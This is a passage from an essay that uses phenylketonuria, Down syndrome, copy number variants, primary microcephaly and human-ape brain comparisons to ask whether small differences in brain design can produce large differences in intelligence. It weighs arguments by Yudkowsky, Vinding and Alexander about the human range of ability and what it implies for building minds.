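The evidence from adults is mixed. Lubout, van Wegberg and colleagues (2026), in *Lower blood phenylalanine concentrations may be of clinical benefit in adults*, followed eight people who started sepiapterin. Most reported better concentration, and four who had first stopped an older drug for a week felt worse as their phenylalanine levels rose. But all eight knew when they were taking a drug, and nobody tested their abilities. In an earlier double-blind trial by Trepp and colleagues, extra phenylalanine affected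 only sustained attention. Those volunteers already had high levels, so a further rise may have made little difference.

### A small cause and a large effect

A person with untreated PKU and an IQ of 40 is 60 points, or four standard deviations, below average, which is as far as someone with an IQ of 160 is above it. The genetic cause can be as small as one letter of DNA. One man in Lubout and colleagues' study has classic PKU because the same letter is wrong in both his copies of the PAH gene, which changes a single amino acid in the enzyme.

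An untreated person with PKU has every part on Yudkowsky's list, so his argument would place that person right beside Einstein in intelligence. PKU is a clear counterexample to the idea that people built to nearly the same plan must have nearly the same abilities.

Phenylketonuria is a less clear counterexample to the proportionality premise, which concerns physical differences between brains. Someone who accepts the premise could reply that a brain that developed with ten times the normal level of phenylalanine, too little dopamine and poor myelin is physically very different from a healthy one. The cause would then be small, but the physical difference would be large, and so would the difference in performance. This reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it can no longer infer from a shared design, or from a short list of genetic differences, that two brains are physically similar.

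PKU also shows that heritability is a poor guide to what can change. In an untreated population, the IQ gap between people with PKU and everyone else is genetic. Early treatment removes most of that gap without changing anyone's genes.

The evidence concerns only the loss of ability. Too much phenylalanine is toxic, and removing the excess at best returns people to the level they would have reached without it. Lowering phenylalanine further doesn't help, because the body needs some. In BioMarin's trial, levels in nine adolescents fell below 30 µmol/L, which doctors regard as too low, and these patients were able to eat more protein. Nobody has found a way to raise a healthy person's IQ by four standard deviations by adjusting one chemical.

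Like faulty copies of KDM5B, PKU is too rare to explain much of the ordinary variation in intelligence. Even if one person in 10,000 had it, went untreated and scored four standard deviations below average, it would account for only about 0.16 per cent of the variance in IQ. Researchers found the diet quickly, about two decades after Følling's discovery, because it only had to protect a brain that otherwise worked. Grace makes the same point with the analogy of broken rocket cars.

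### More than a thousand genes

Faults in many other single genes also cause intellectual disability. *Biallelic variants in GTF3C3 result in an autosomal recessive disorder* reports that SysNDD, an expert-maintained database, lists 1,120 genes that cause disability when both copies are faulty, as in PKU, 685 for which one faulty copy is enough, and 141 on the X chromosome. Some genes may appear in more than one group, so the true total is between 1,120 and 1,946. *Systematic analysis of genetic and phenotypic characteristics reveals antisense oligonucleotide therapy potential* counts 1,773 different genes for the wider class of neurodevelopmental disorders. Geneticists have no comparable list of single variants that raise IQ by tens of points.

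Some of these genes act inside neurons rather than in the liver. SYNGAP1 codes for a protein that limits the strengthening of synapses, and people with one faulty copy make too little of it. In mice with the same fault, some synapses mature too early, while the brain's circuits are still forming. In fragile X syndrome, a short repeated sequence in the FMR1 gene expands to more than 200 copies, and cells switch the gene off. Neurons then lack a protein that limits the production of other proteins at synapses.

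## Down syndrome and other extra or missing pieces of chromosome

In PKU and the other single-gene disorders, a gene makes a faulty product or too little of it. People can also lose ability when all their genes work but they have the wrong number of copies of some of them (the wrong gene dosage). A cell with three copies of a gene instead of two generally makes about 1.5 times as much of its product, and a cell with one copy makes about half as much.

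Down syndrome occurs in about one in 700 births, according to *Brain volumes, cognitive, and adaptive skills in school-age children with Down syndrome*. People with the condition usually have three copies of chromosome 21 in every cell instead of two. The third copy increases the output of a little over 200 of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes, but adds no new genes.

### IQ and the brain in Down syndrome

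The typical IQ in Down syndrome is 30 to 70, according to *Assessing general cognitive and adaptive abilities in adults with Down syndrome*, though *Distinct neuroanatomical and neuropsychological features of Down syndrome* mentions a few children who score in the average range. Scores are highest in childhood. By adulthood they are usually between 25 and 55, according to *Down syndrome and DYRK1A overexpression*.

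A child's IQ score can fall without the child losing skills. IQ compares people of the same age, so a child whose learning slows down gets a lower score even while gaining skills every year. In one group followed into adulthood, vocabulary and comprehension did decline after about age 20, but the ability to analyse patterns did not. Later in adulthood, Alzheimer's disease becomes a major cause of decline, and some estimates put the lifetime risk of dementia for people with Down syndrome as high as 90 per cent.

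By adulthood, the brains of people with Down syndrome are about 20 per cent smaller than average for body size, according to *From neurodevelopment to neurodegeneration*. In UK Biobank, the standard deviation (SD) of brain volume was 9.5 per cent of the average, so this is a shortfall of about 2.1 SDs. With a correlation of 0.25 between brain volume and IQ, that shortfall predicts a loss of 0.25 × 2.1 × 15, or about 8 points. Someone with Down syndrome and an IQ of 50 is 50 points below average, so the smaller volume predicts only a small part of the loss.

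The shortage of cells is larger and starts before birth. *Developmental deficits and staging of dynamics of age associated Alzheimer's disease neurodegeneration* cites cell counts from the main regions of the fetal brain at 19 weeks. Fetuses with Down syndrome had 6.85 billion cells, 34 per cent fewer than the 10.4 billion in other fetuses. If adults had the same shortage of neurons, the Danish average of 21 billion in the neocortex would fall to about 14 billion. One of the 94 Danes, from the general population, had only 14.7 billion, so neuron number alone probably doesn't explain the disability. The fetal count also includes cells of every type, many of which have yet to divide, so the adult shortage could be different.

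Excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, seem to be harmed more than inhibitory neurons, which make others less likely to fire. Researchers suspect that the resulting imbalance also contributes to the disability.

The gene DYRK1A is a leading candidate for contributing to Down syndrome. It codes for an enzyme that helps control when dividing cells in the fetal brain stop dividing and become neurons. People with only one working copy also have an intellectual disability, usually with a small head, so the brain seems to need an intermediate amount of the enzyme. Another candidate, APP, codes for the protein that forms Alzheimer's plaques, and helps explain the high risk of dementia in people with Down syndrome. Neither gene accounts for the whole syndrome.

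### Two deletions compared within families

Other people have an extra or missing piece of a chromosome. Geneticists call such a change a copy number variant if the piece is longer than 1,000 letters of DNA. They name many of these variants by location, such as 16p11.2, a band on the short arm of chromosome 16.

The common deletion at 16p11.2 removes about 600,000 DNA letters and 29 genes from one of a person's two copies of chromosome 16. Nearly identical sequences lie on either side of this stretch and sometimes line up wrongly when egg or sperm cells form, so the same piece is lost repeatedly. *The pleiotropic spectrum of proximal 16p11.2 CNVs* reports the deletion in about one in 3,100 people, across samples totalling 773,247. Because carriers have lost the same genes, researchers can study how one change affects people who otherwise differ.

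Moreno-De-Luca, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Parental Cognitive, Behavioral, and Motor Profiles in Clinical Variability*, studied 56 people with a new deletion, one that neither parent had. This matters because a parent with the deletion would probably score lower too and might find it harder to support a child's learning.

| Group | Average IQ | SD | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
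| Carriers | 86 | 15 | 54 |
| Siblings without the deletion | 106 | 10 | 38 |
| Parents (average of the two) | 112 | 10 | 54 couples or single parents |

Comparing carriers with their parents puts the effect of the deletion at 25.5 points, or 1.7 SDs, which is probably too high. Parents who score far above average owe part of their score to luck and circumstances that they don't pass on, so their children tend to score closer to 100. This regression to the mean would have lowered the carriers' scores even without the deletion. The 20-point gap between carriers and siblings is a better estimate, although not every family had a sibling who took the test.

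A deletion at 22q11.2, on chromosome 22, does more harm. In *Within-family influences on dimensional neurobehavioral traits in a high-risk genetic model*, Fiksinski, Heung and colleagues (2022) tested 82 adults with a new deletion and 148 of their parents. The adults with the deletion but no psychotic illness scored 1.93 SDs, or 29 points, below their parents. The parents averaged about 104, so regression to the mean can explain only a couple of these points. The deletion also raises the risk of schizophrenia about 25-fold, and carriers with schizophrenia scored another 12 points lower.

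### The same loss in different families

Carriers of the same deletion still differ widely. *Influence of Parent-of-Origin on Intellectual Outcomes in the Chromosome 22q11.2 Deletion Syndrome* describes a sample of 535 people with the 22q11.2 deletion. Among those who had not inherited it, IQs ranged from 50, the lowest score the researchers included, to 116. Family background explains part of the variation. Carriers' IQs correlated with their parents' at 0.42 for 16p11.2 and 0.55 for 22q11.2, about as strongly as children's IQs do in other families.

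If a deletion lowers IQ by a fixed amount, a carrier's expected score depends on what the score would have been without it. Moreno-De-Luca's siblings averaged 6 points above 100 and their parents 12 points above, so the siblings kept about half of their parents' advantage. A rough formula is therefore

expected IQ = 100 + 0.5 × (parents' average − 100) − loss from the deletion.

| Parents' average IQ | Without the deletion | With a 25-point loss | With a 20-point loss |
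|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 110 | 85 | 90 |
| 90 | 95 | 70 | 75 |

Subtracting 25 points directly from the parents' averages would give 95 and 65, which exaggerates the gap between the two children. The line that Moreno-De-Luca and colleagues fitted to their carriers' scores has a slope of 0.38 and gives the children scores of about 89 and 78, which are closer to the 20-point column.

Doctors usually consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability when IQ is below about 70. The deletion has lowered both children's IQs by the same number of points, but the first child is still well above that limit, while the second is near it. Doctors who look only at diagnoses may conclude that the deletion hasn't affected the first child.

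We can't tell from the correlation between parents and carriers how much of the family influence is genetic. People who inherited the 22q11.2 deletion had a median IQ of 67, compared with 77 for those with a new deletion. A parent with the deletion may pass on other unfavourable variants, but may also have less money or education. *Parental Education Predicts Longitudinal IQ Trajectories in 22q11.2 Deletion Syndrome* reports that the parents' education helps predict how carriers' IQs develop.

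Down syndrome shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Moreno-De-Luca and colleagues cite a 1976 study in which the IQs of children with Down syndrome who lived at home correlated with their mothers' at 0.42 and their fathers' at 0.50. Those children scored about 48 points below the level expected from their parents. Children in institutions scored 79 points below, but families may have been more likely to institutionalize the most severely affected children.

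### Abilities that a single score hides

These conditions also don't lower every ability equally, so treating them as a fixed loss of IQ is a simplification. Williams syndrome, in which a deletion removes about 26 genes from one copy of chromosome 7, is the best-known example. Most people with it have a mild or moderate intellectual disability. They often have a good vocabulary for their overall IQ and recognise faces well, but have great trouble copying a pattern with blocks or drawing an object so that its parts fit together.

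People with Down syndrome tend to do worse on verbal tasks than on non-verbal ones. Someone with Williams syndrome and someone with Down syndrome could both have an IQ of 60, the first because of poor spatial skills and the second because of poor language.

The 22q11.2 deletion has a less extreme profile. Among carriers without psychotic illness in Fiksinski's study, the deletion lowered verbal IQ by 1.47 SDs and performance IQ, which is measured with visual and spatial tasks, by 2.07 SDs. The overall IQ loss of 1.93 SDs doesn't show this 9-point difference between the two.

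This is a problem for Yudkowsky's line, which gives each mind a single position. A person with Williams syndrome would have different positions on it for tests of storytelling and drawing. A score for *g* has the same problem, because a deletion can disrupt the usual correlations between abilities.

### Predicting the loss from the missing genes

Most copy number variants are too rare for anyone to collect a sample of carriers. In *Genome wide analysis of gene dosage in 24,092 individuals*, Huguet, Schramm and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the effect of any deletion or duplication from the genes inside it. They looked for all deletions and duplications longer than 50,000 DNA letters in 20,151 people from general-population samples and 3,941 from autism studies.

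The model is based on how poorly people tolerate damage to each gene. Suppose chance mutations should have given 50 people in a large DNA database a broken copy of a gene, but only two have one. Natural selection has probably removed the others, so the gene is intolerant of damage. A score called pLI gives the probability that a gene is intolerant.

Huguet and colleagues separately totaled the pLI scores of the genes in each person's deletions and duplications, then fitted a straight line relating these totals to intelligence. In the general-population samples, each deleted point of pLI lowered IQ by 2.7 points and each duplicated point by 0.75. A deletion that removes ten genes, four with a score of 1 and six with a score of 0, should therefore lower IQ by 4 × 2.7 = 10.8 points, and a duplication of the same genes should lower it by 3.

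Weighting the genes by pLI seems to matter. *A review of the cognitive impact* describes several population studies in which neither the number of rare variants nor the number of genes affected predicted general ability. But *Copy Number Variant Risk Scores Associated With Cognition, Psychopathology, and Brain Structure* reports that pLI totals did predict scores in young people in Philadelphia, and that deletions again had a stronger effect than duplications.

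Huguet and colleagues tested their predictions against published estimates for 47 recurrent variants, using a version of the model with a finer measure of intolerance and a separate allowance for genes known to cause disability. Agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. They call this "78% accuracy", but it isn't the percentage of predictions that were right. The figure describes how well the model predicts the average effect of a variant, not the IQ of a person who has it. The published estimates are uncertain, and where a clinical figure disagreed with one from UK Biobank, the researchers used the average of the two.

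The losses from individual genes seem to be additive. The effect per unit of intolerance stayed about the same when the researchers left out people with large deletions, and the same model predicted the effect of the whole extra chromosome in Down syndrome reasonably well. A minority of genes do much more harm than the rest. Deleting an intolerant gene already known to cause intellectual disability lowered IQ by an average of 20 points, and duplicating one lowered it by 9.

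The paper's title also claims that 10,000 genes affect cognitive ability. The researchers sorted genes into four groups by tolerance, rather than testing them one by one, and found that deletions lowered intelligence on average in three of the groups, which contain 10,184 genes in total. Many genes in a group could have no effect, or even a slight positive one, and the average would still be negative. The intolerance scores can also be misleading, because selection removes damage to genes for fertility as well as to genes for the brain.

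Extra or missing pieces of chromosome, like rare mutations in single genes, can have large effects on carriers but explain little of the ordinary range of intelligence. In the combined sample, deletions explained 0.5 per cent of the variance and duplications 0.1 per cent, when both were scored by pLI.

### Carriers who never reach a clinic

Most people who know they have a copy number variant found out because a doctor ordered a test to explain a problem. Carriers without problems seldom take the test, so studies of clinic patients overestimate the average harm. Comparing carriers with their relatives accounts for family background but doesn't remove this bias, because the child was still tested because they were struggling.

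A deletion at 16p12.1 illustrates the difficulty. *Genetic modifiers and ascertainment drive variable expressivity of complex disorders* describes 124 families, most of which researchers found through a child with delayed development. These children had a non-verbal IQ almost 2 SDs lower. Yet 93 per cent of them had inherited the deletion from a parent, who often had milder problems. The parents are a biased sample in the other direction, since people with severe disabilities rarely have children.

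Population samples include carriers whom no doctor has referred. In Iceland, a study of more than 100,000 people without an obvious disorder found 43 with the 16p11.2 deletion. None met the threshold for a diagnosis, but they had a variety of cognitive deficits. *Dose response of the 16p11.2 distal copy number variant on intracranial volume* gives Icelandic figures for a neighbouring stretch of the chromosome, also in people without a diagnosis. The median IQ was 68.5 with a deletion, 93 with a duplication and 101.5 with neither. Only four people had the deletion, so their median is very rough, but selective referral to clinics can't explain the gap.

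Other population samples give much smaller losses. In UK Biobank, the largest effect of any variant in Huguet's comparison was 0.4 SDs, or 6 points, even though the variants included the 16p11.2 deletion, whose carriers scored 20 points below their siblings. Huguet and colleagues think UK Biobank underestimates the harm of the more damaging variants, while clinical samples greatly overestimate the harm of small ones. UK Biobank volunteers are healthier and better educated than average, and noise in the short reasoning test shrinks any difference measured in SDs. The true loss for 16p11.2 therefore probably lies between 6 and 20 points.

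Huguet's team also tested their pLI model on 132 families from a clinic. Each deleted point of pLI lowered IQ by 2.2 points in these families, compared with 2.7 in the general population. If clinical bias had created the effect, the loss should have been clearly larger in the clinic families. The bias does seem to have mattered for psychiatric disorders, since *Population-Based Risk of Psychiatric Disorders Associated With Recurrent Copy Number Variants* reports that several variants were more common in Denmark, and less risky, than earlier estimates had suggested.

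### Why so few changes raise ability

Clinical bias is an even bigger problem when looking for variants that raise cognitive ability, because people don't go to a doctor about high ability. A fair search therefore has to use population samples. Geneticists searched six such samples, totaling 258,292 people, and found nine deletions and ten duplications that lowered cognitive ability. They found one variant associated with higher ability, a duplication of four genes at 2q12.3, which 36 people had.

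That result needs confirmation in other samples. The search could also have missed rarer gains, since only a few hundred genes had enough carriers to test individually. But if large gains were nearly as common as losses, deletions in Huguet's groups of genes should not have shown such consistent losses.

This asymmetry fits a shared design that selection has adjusted over a long time. If the amount of each gene's product is already close to the best one, making 50% less or 50% more will usually do harm. For example, both too little and too much DYRK1A cause disability. Other genes may be less finely balanced, and for many of them a change in one direction may matter much more than a change in the other. *Mirror effect of genomic deletions and duplications on cognitive ability* reports that the effects of deletions and duplications ran in opposite directions across the regions of the cortex.

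But the asymmetry doesn't show that the design is close to the best possible. Deleting random lines from a mediocre computer program seldom improves it either. The size of the change also matters. The geneticist Ronald Fisher compared an organism to a microscope that is slightly out of focus, where a tiny turn of the knob has a nearly even chance of sharpening the image and a large turn almost always blurs it. Halving the output of 29 genes is a large change, while each common variant in a polygenic score makes only a tiny one, so Hsu could still be right that thousands of them would add up to a far better brain.

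Like PKU, these losses count against inferring a small difference in ability from a small genetic difference. The 16p11.2 deletion removes about one ten-thousandth of a person's DNA and, judging by comparison with siblings, lowers IQ by more than one SD. But as with Grace's broken fuel tanks, an engineer can't learn from these losses how to raise ability.

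## Small brains and ape brains as tests of whether small changes have large effects

Nearly all the small genetic changes known to have a large effect on ability lower it. The clearest large gain came during human evolution, as the brain grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. But size and design probably changed together, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Some people are born with brains that have a human design but aren't much larger than an ape's, and their abilities help to separate the effects of size from those of design.

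### How faults in one gene shrink the cortex

In primary microcephaly, the brain is far smaller than normal at birth. People with the most common inherited form have two faulty copies of the ASPM gene. Johnson, Staib and colleagues (2018) report that these faults reduce the volume of the cortex by at least half.

The neurons of the cortex come from progenitor cells in the fetal brain. Early on, each progenitor usually divides into two progenitors, so their number doubles. Later, more and more divisions produce neurons, which don't divide again. The ASPM protein sits at the ends of the spindle, the structure that pulls chromosomes apart when a cell divides. According to Létard, Drunat and colleagues, in *Autosomal recessive primary microcephaly due to ASPM mutations*, ASPM keeps progenitors making more progenitors. In mice that lack it, many progenitors stop dividing too soon and their supply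 runs out. Human progenitors may not fail in exactly the same way, but *What primary microcephaly can tell us about brain growth* (2006) also attributes primary microcephaly in humans to faulty cell division that leaves too few neurons.

A slight change in these divisions can halve the cortex. Starting from one progenitor, ten rounds of doubling give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 progenitors, while nine rounds give 512. The number also falls by about half if all ten rounds take place but 13 per cent of the divisions in each round produce one progenitor and one neuron instead of two progenitors. It then grows by a factor of 1.87 per round instead of 2, and ends at 1.87¹⁰, or about 523.

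ASPM mutations shrink some parts of the brain more than others. *Abnormal spindle-like microcephaly-associated (ASPM) mutations strongly disrupt neocortical structure* compares brain scans of seven patients and 39 healthy people of similar age. Nearly every region of the patients' cortex had lost at least half its volume, but the hippocampus and surrounding areas had shrunk much less. The patients' memory was normal, but they did badly on tests of other mental abilities.

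### IQ and speech with half a cortex

*Genetic Primary Microcephalies* (Farcy, Hachour and colleagues, 2023) gives an average IQ of 57.5 for 40 people with faulty ASPM, with a range of 40 to 82. The true average is probably lower, because some patients can't take an IQ test. Six of the 14 children Létard's team tested couldn't manage the standard IQ tests.

The patients' loss is larger than the correlation between brain volume and IQ in healthy people would predict. Half of the average brain volume in UK Biobank is 584 cubic centimetres, which is 5.3 SDs below average. With a correlation of 0.25, the expected loss is 5.3 × 0.25 × 15, or about 20 points, but the patients are 42 points below average. Either volume matters more at the extremes, or ASPM faults also harm the brain in other ways. One possible harm is the loss of cells that make myelin. Frontiers Journals' *Primate ASPM knockout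 causes severe microcephaly and oligodendrocyte loss in the brain* (2025) describes a macaque in which researchers had disabled the gene. It had a very small brain and lacked many of these cells. One animal is weak evidence, but mice are poor substitutes because their cortex is smooth and a thousand times smaller than a human one. Ferrets have a folded cortex, and according to Neuroscience News' *One Gene Spurred Growth of Key Brain Area*, losing the gene shrinks their brains by 25 to 40 per cent.

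Head size also predicts IQ poorly among the patients. Eight of the children in Létard's study took a standard IQ test. The two with the smallest heads, almost nine SDs below average in circumference, had IQs of 64 and 55, while the one with the largest head, 3.9 SDs below average, had an IQ of 58. The correlation between head size and IQ across all eight is about 0.03. Eight children are too few to rule out a real relationship, but something other than size clearly matters.

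One of the eight, a five-year-old boy with a head size 6.4 SDs below average, did not have an intellectual disability. He scored 75 on the verbal part of the test and 90 on the visual-spatial part. The researchers marked his overall IQ of 82 as invalid, but judged his separate scores to be normal or low average. *The molecular landscape of ASPM mutations in primary microcephaly* (Nicholas, Swanson and colleagues, 2008) had found no such case, and concluded that a faulty ASPM gene in a baby with a very small head would predict intellectual disability. The paper also lists other disorders, including Bloom syndrome, in which people can have normal intelligence with a head size more than four SDs below average.

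Every patient over three in *Expanding the clinical and neuroradiologic phenotype of primary microcephaly* had a language delay, and only 17 per cent of the children in Létard's study used full sentences at three. Many later speak in short sentences, though some use mostly single words. As adults, some can learn a craft or a service job, but they usually can't live independently.

Faults in another gene, WDR62, disturb the shape of the cortex as well as making the brain small, so they give a rough idea of how much the shape matters. The cortex is usually thick, with broad, simple folds, and about 30 per cent of patients have worse malformations, such as clefts or misplaced neurons. Farcy and colleagues report an average IQ of 51.8 for 11 children with WDR62 faults, only about six points below the average for people with ASPM faults. The comparison is rough, because six of the 17 children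 in the group have no IQ score.

### People with chimpanzee-sized brains

The brains of people with primary microcephaly typically weigh about 430 grams, compared with 1,450 grams for an unaffected man. Chimpanzee brains measure 275 to 500 cubic centimetres, and a cubic centimetre of brain weighs slightly more than a gram, so some people with the condition have brains no larger than a chimpanzee's. Those with faulty ASPM genes may have somewhat larger brains, because their cerebellum and brain stem are less reduced in size than their cortex.

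Yet even people with an IQ of 57, a score that only about two people in 1,000 fall below, have abilities that no chimpanzee has. Many people with primary microcephaly learn to speak in sentences just from hearing others talk. In the best-known attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language, the animals learned a hundred or more signs after years of training, but mostly produced short, repetitive strings. Some of those chimpanzees grew up in human homes, so a lack of exposure to language doesn't explain the difference.

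This is good evidence that human and chimpanzee brains differ in more than size. It supports Yudkowsky's claim that the village idiot is closer in design to Einstein than to a chimp. But it does little to show that people with the same design must have similar abilities, since the man with an IQ of 57 and his unaffected brother also share a design.

Microcephaly is also not a clear counterexample to the proportionality premise, for the same reason as PKU. The genetic fault is tiny, often a single wrong letter in each copy of ASPM, but a cortex half the normal size is a large physical difference.

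### Neuron counts in humans and apes

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel compared how brains change with size in different groups of animals and argued in 2009 that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain on a larger scale. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so the number of neurons grows more slowly than the brain. In primates, neurons stay about the same size, so a brain ten times as heavy has about ten times as many. By her estimate, a rodent brain weighing 1.5 kilograms would have about 12 billion neurons and a primate brain of that weight about 93 billion. Her laboratory's figure for the human brain is 86 billion, which is close to the primate estimate.

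Her laboratory's estimates for other apes are less direct, because they partly extrapolate from other primates.

| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | about 33 billion | about 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | about 6 billion |

Someone whose cortex is half the usual size would have about 8 billion cortical neurons at normal density, fewer than the estimate for a gorilla. If that is right, the number of cortical neurons can't explain why people with microcephaly talk and gorillas don't.

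Herculano-Houzel found that people have about as many neurons as expected for a primate with a brain of that size. This doesn't show how those neurons connect, how long they take to mature or what they do, so human brains could still work differently from other primate brains even if their neurons are of the same kind.

### Human genes that make more neurons

The human cortex has about 2.7 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, a difference of about 1.4 doublings. Geneticists have found several genes that seem to give human neural progenitor cells more opportunities to divide, so changes in a few genes may account for some of the extra neurons.

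One of them, ARHGAP11B, arose as a partial copy of an older gene after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, so chimpanzees don't have it. A later change to a single DNA letter altered how cells read the copy and gave its protein a new ending. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and their colleagues in Dresden added the gene to mouse embryos. The embryos made more of the progenitor cells that are abundant in the human fetal brain, and in some embryos the normally smooth cortex began to fold. In 2020 the Dresden group reported that marmosets, small monkeys with a nearly smooth cortex, also developed a larger and more folded cortex when they carried the gene. The researchers ended those pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows how the gene would have affected the monkeys' abilities.

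Researchers have also tested the gene in organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Adding it to chimpanzee organoids increased the number of these progenitors, and blocking it in human organoids reduced the number to about the chimpanzee level. The second result is important because an added gene can have effects that it doesn't normally have.

Copying errors also produced NOTCH2NL, a small family of genes. Chimpanzees and gorillas have only broken versions. The genes strengthen a signal that keeps progenitors dividing instead of turning into neurons. In 2018 David Haussler's team in California removed them from human stem cells and found that the resulting organoids matured sooner and stayed smaller. That year Pierre Vanderhaeghen's team in Belgium found that an extra dose made human progenitors multiply for longer. The genes lie in a region of chromosome 1 where missing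 DNA is associated with small heads and extra DNA with large ones, though other genes there could also be responsible.

Evans estimates in *Adaptive evolution of ASPM* that the ASPM protein has gained one advantageous amino acid change every 300,000 to 400,000 years since the human lineage split from chimpanzees. If the split was six million years ago, that makes 15 to 20 changes in a protein of 3,477 amino acids. This pattern suggests that selection favoured the changes, but it doesn't show that they enlarged the brain, because a gene can be necessary for a large brain without having caused the increase in size.

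None of these experiments produced anything close to human ability. Mice with ARHGAP11B had a larger cortex as adults and did better on some tests of flexible memory. The genes explain part of the growth in the brain, but that doesn't establish whether the growth explains the difference in ability.

### Whether evolution improved the algorithms

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that human brains process information in better ways and aren't just larger. His main reason is how long human evolution took. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if quadrupling the size of the brain of *Australopithecus*, an ape-like human ancestor, had been enough to make a human, he argues, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner.

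Yudkowsky's argument depends on nothing else having held back brain growth. He mentions one possible obstacle, the difficulty of getting a large head through the birth canal, but doubts it is a hard limit because some people have unusually large heads. Food may have been another obstacle. Herculano-Houzel has argued that an ape eating raw food would not have enough hours in the day to feed as many neurons as a human has, and that cooking removed this limit. If so, brains could have stayed small for a long time even though extra neurons would have been useful.

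Yudkowsky has a better argument about how brain size and algorithms interact. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19 per cent, and more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favour a slightly smaller brain, which saves energy. But human ancestors' brains grew. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made each additional neuron more useful, so that a larger brain became worth the extra energy. Economists have seen the same pattern with lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light in total.

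Better algorithms and larger brains could have reinforced each other, but the inference assumes that the algorithms improved. Brains might also have grown because life in larger groups made intelligence more valuable, or because food became easier to get. Microcephaly provides more direct support for Yudkowsky's conclusion, since people with the condition keep many distinctively human abilities despite having much smaller brains.

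He is more cautious about the effect of brain size alone. He accepts that larger brains must have brought some benefit, and notes that the fourfold growth shows that large gains in ability don't always need a hundred times the hardware. He admits that this gives almost no idea of how much ability would grow if only brain size increased.

### Language and culture

Yudkowsky also discusses a reason to think that human brains are less special than they look. People reached the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but there are far more people, and they can pass on what they learn. The more we credit this success to population size and writing, the less we credit to the brain itself. He imagines someone replying that chimpanzees would still never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from one brain to another. He then points out that the gains from starting to accumulate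 knowledge may happen only once, because a species that has already started can get better at it but can't start again.

Magnus Vinding, a Danish philosopher, takes this much further in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, where he calls symbolic language and cumulative technology "zero-to-one" differences. For example, chimpanzees have no physics, whereas any later improvement in human physics will start from theories that already work fairly well. He adds that most of the leap happened between early and modern humans, through culture. People who lived tens of thousands of years ago could presumably have learned calculus if someone had been there to teach them.

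Vinding also denies that individual humans outperform chimpanzees at everything, and says that chimpanzees have better working memory. The evidence for better working memory is weaker than he suggests. It comes largely from Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who could recall the positions of numbers shown on a screen for a fraction of a second. Ayumu had practised a great deal, and people who later practised the same task did about as well.

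Vinding's account of culture explains why the gap in achievements is much larger than the gap in neurons. It doesn't explain why chimpanzees that grow up among people fail to pick up the culture, while people with half a cortex pick up a good deal of it. Vinding accepts that the human brain is uniquely good at learning from others, so he doesn't need to deny that it differs in design. The disagreement is about how big that difference had to be. A modest improvement in each person's ability to learn from others could let knowledge accumulate for the first time, and the group's achievements would then grow enormously while brains stayed the same.

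If that is what happened, the small change that separates humans from apes had a large effect only because it crossed a threshold. The human-ape difference would then be a poor guide to what happens when a machine that can already use human language and knowledge becomes slightly more capable.

### Comparing the gap between people with the gap to apes

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander uses brain volume to ask whether the range of human ability might be wide. In a sample of 46 men, volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a gap of 450. The largest chimpanzee brain is 500 cubic centimetres, 550 less than the smallest brain in the sample. Alexander calls the two gaps about the same and suggests that Einstein may be as far above the village idiot as the village idiot is above a chimp.

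The subtraction slightly favors his case, because it compares the smallest human brain with the largest chimpanzee brain. A mid-range chimpanzee brain, at about 390, is 660 below the smallest human one. The gap between humans looks even smaller as a ratio, since the largest human brain is 1.4 times the size of the smallest, while the smallest is 2.7 times the size of the mid-range chimpanzee's.

Cortical neuron counts are more favourable to Alexander. The Danes with the most and the fewest differed by 17 billion, while the one with the fewest had only about 9 billion more than a chimpanzee. But the human and chimpanzee counts come from different methods, whose results can differ by several billion neurons even when both are used on humans.

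A more basic problem is that the men with the smallest and largest brains in the sample aren't the village idiot and Einstein. People with IQs of 55 and 145 should differ in brain volume by only about 166 cubic centimetres on average, less than a third of the gap between the smallest man's brain and the largest chimpanzee's. Einstein's brain, at 1,230 grams, would have been in the lower half of Alexander's range. Since some people with chimpanzee-sized brains can talk, a cubic centimetre of brain can't correspond to the same amount of ability in both species.

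Alexander calls the comparison a very weak proxy, and he has another reason to take a wide range seriously. Humans might be to intelligence what whales are to size, so far beyond other animals that small relative differences between humans are huge in absolute terms. Whales are so much larger than other animals that two kinds of blue whale differ by more in size than a bacterium and an elephant do. They evolved from a land mammal in a few million years, once size was an advantage in their way of life and their body could be scaled up.

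The analogy shows that such a range is possible, but the two blue whales look further apart than the bacterium and the elephant only because Alexander measures the gap in absolute terms. In relative terms, the whales are nearly identical.

Vinding uses chess to argue for a wide human range. A beginner has a rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882, and estimates put perfect play at around 3,600. The gap between a beginner and Carlsen is about three and a half times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play, the reverse of what Yudkowsky's line would suggest. But chess may be unusual, because perfect play probably leads to a draw, which limits how far any player can get ahead of a very good one. Most of the gap between a beginner and Carlsen also comes from study, so it doesn't measure a difference in brains.

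Alexander considers how people with similar brains could differ greatly in chess ability. He imagines a child whose parents have locked her fast gaming computer so that it runs only *Minecraft*. She builds a calculator out of the game's blocks, but it works extremely slowly despite the computer's speed. Brains that evolved for climbing and throwing might play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and a good player might be someone who has found a more direct way to use the brain's computing power. He then objects to his own idea, noting that people also differ greatly in how well they drive, even though driving relies on vision and movement, which brains evolved to handle.

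### What small changes would mean for someone building a mind

If people with almost the same brains have very different abilities, then small changes in a brain's structure, how it learns or what it learns from can have large effects. That would contradict the proportionality premise, so similar performance would not follow from similar brains. But it would also strengthen the argument from design alone, because someone with a machine about as capable as an ordinary person's brain might greatly improve it with a few minor changes, however wide the human range is.

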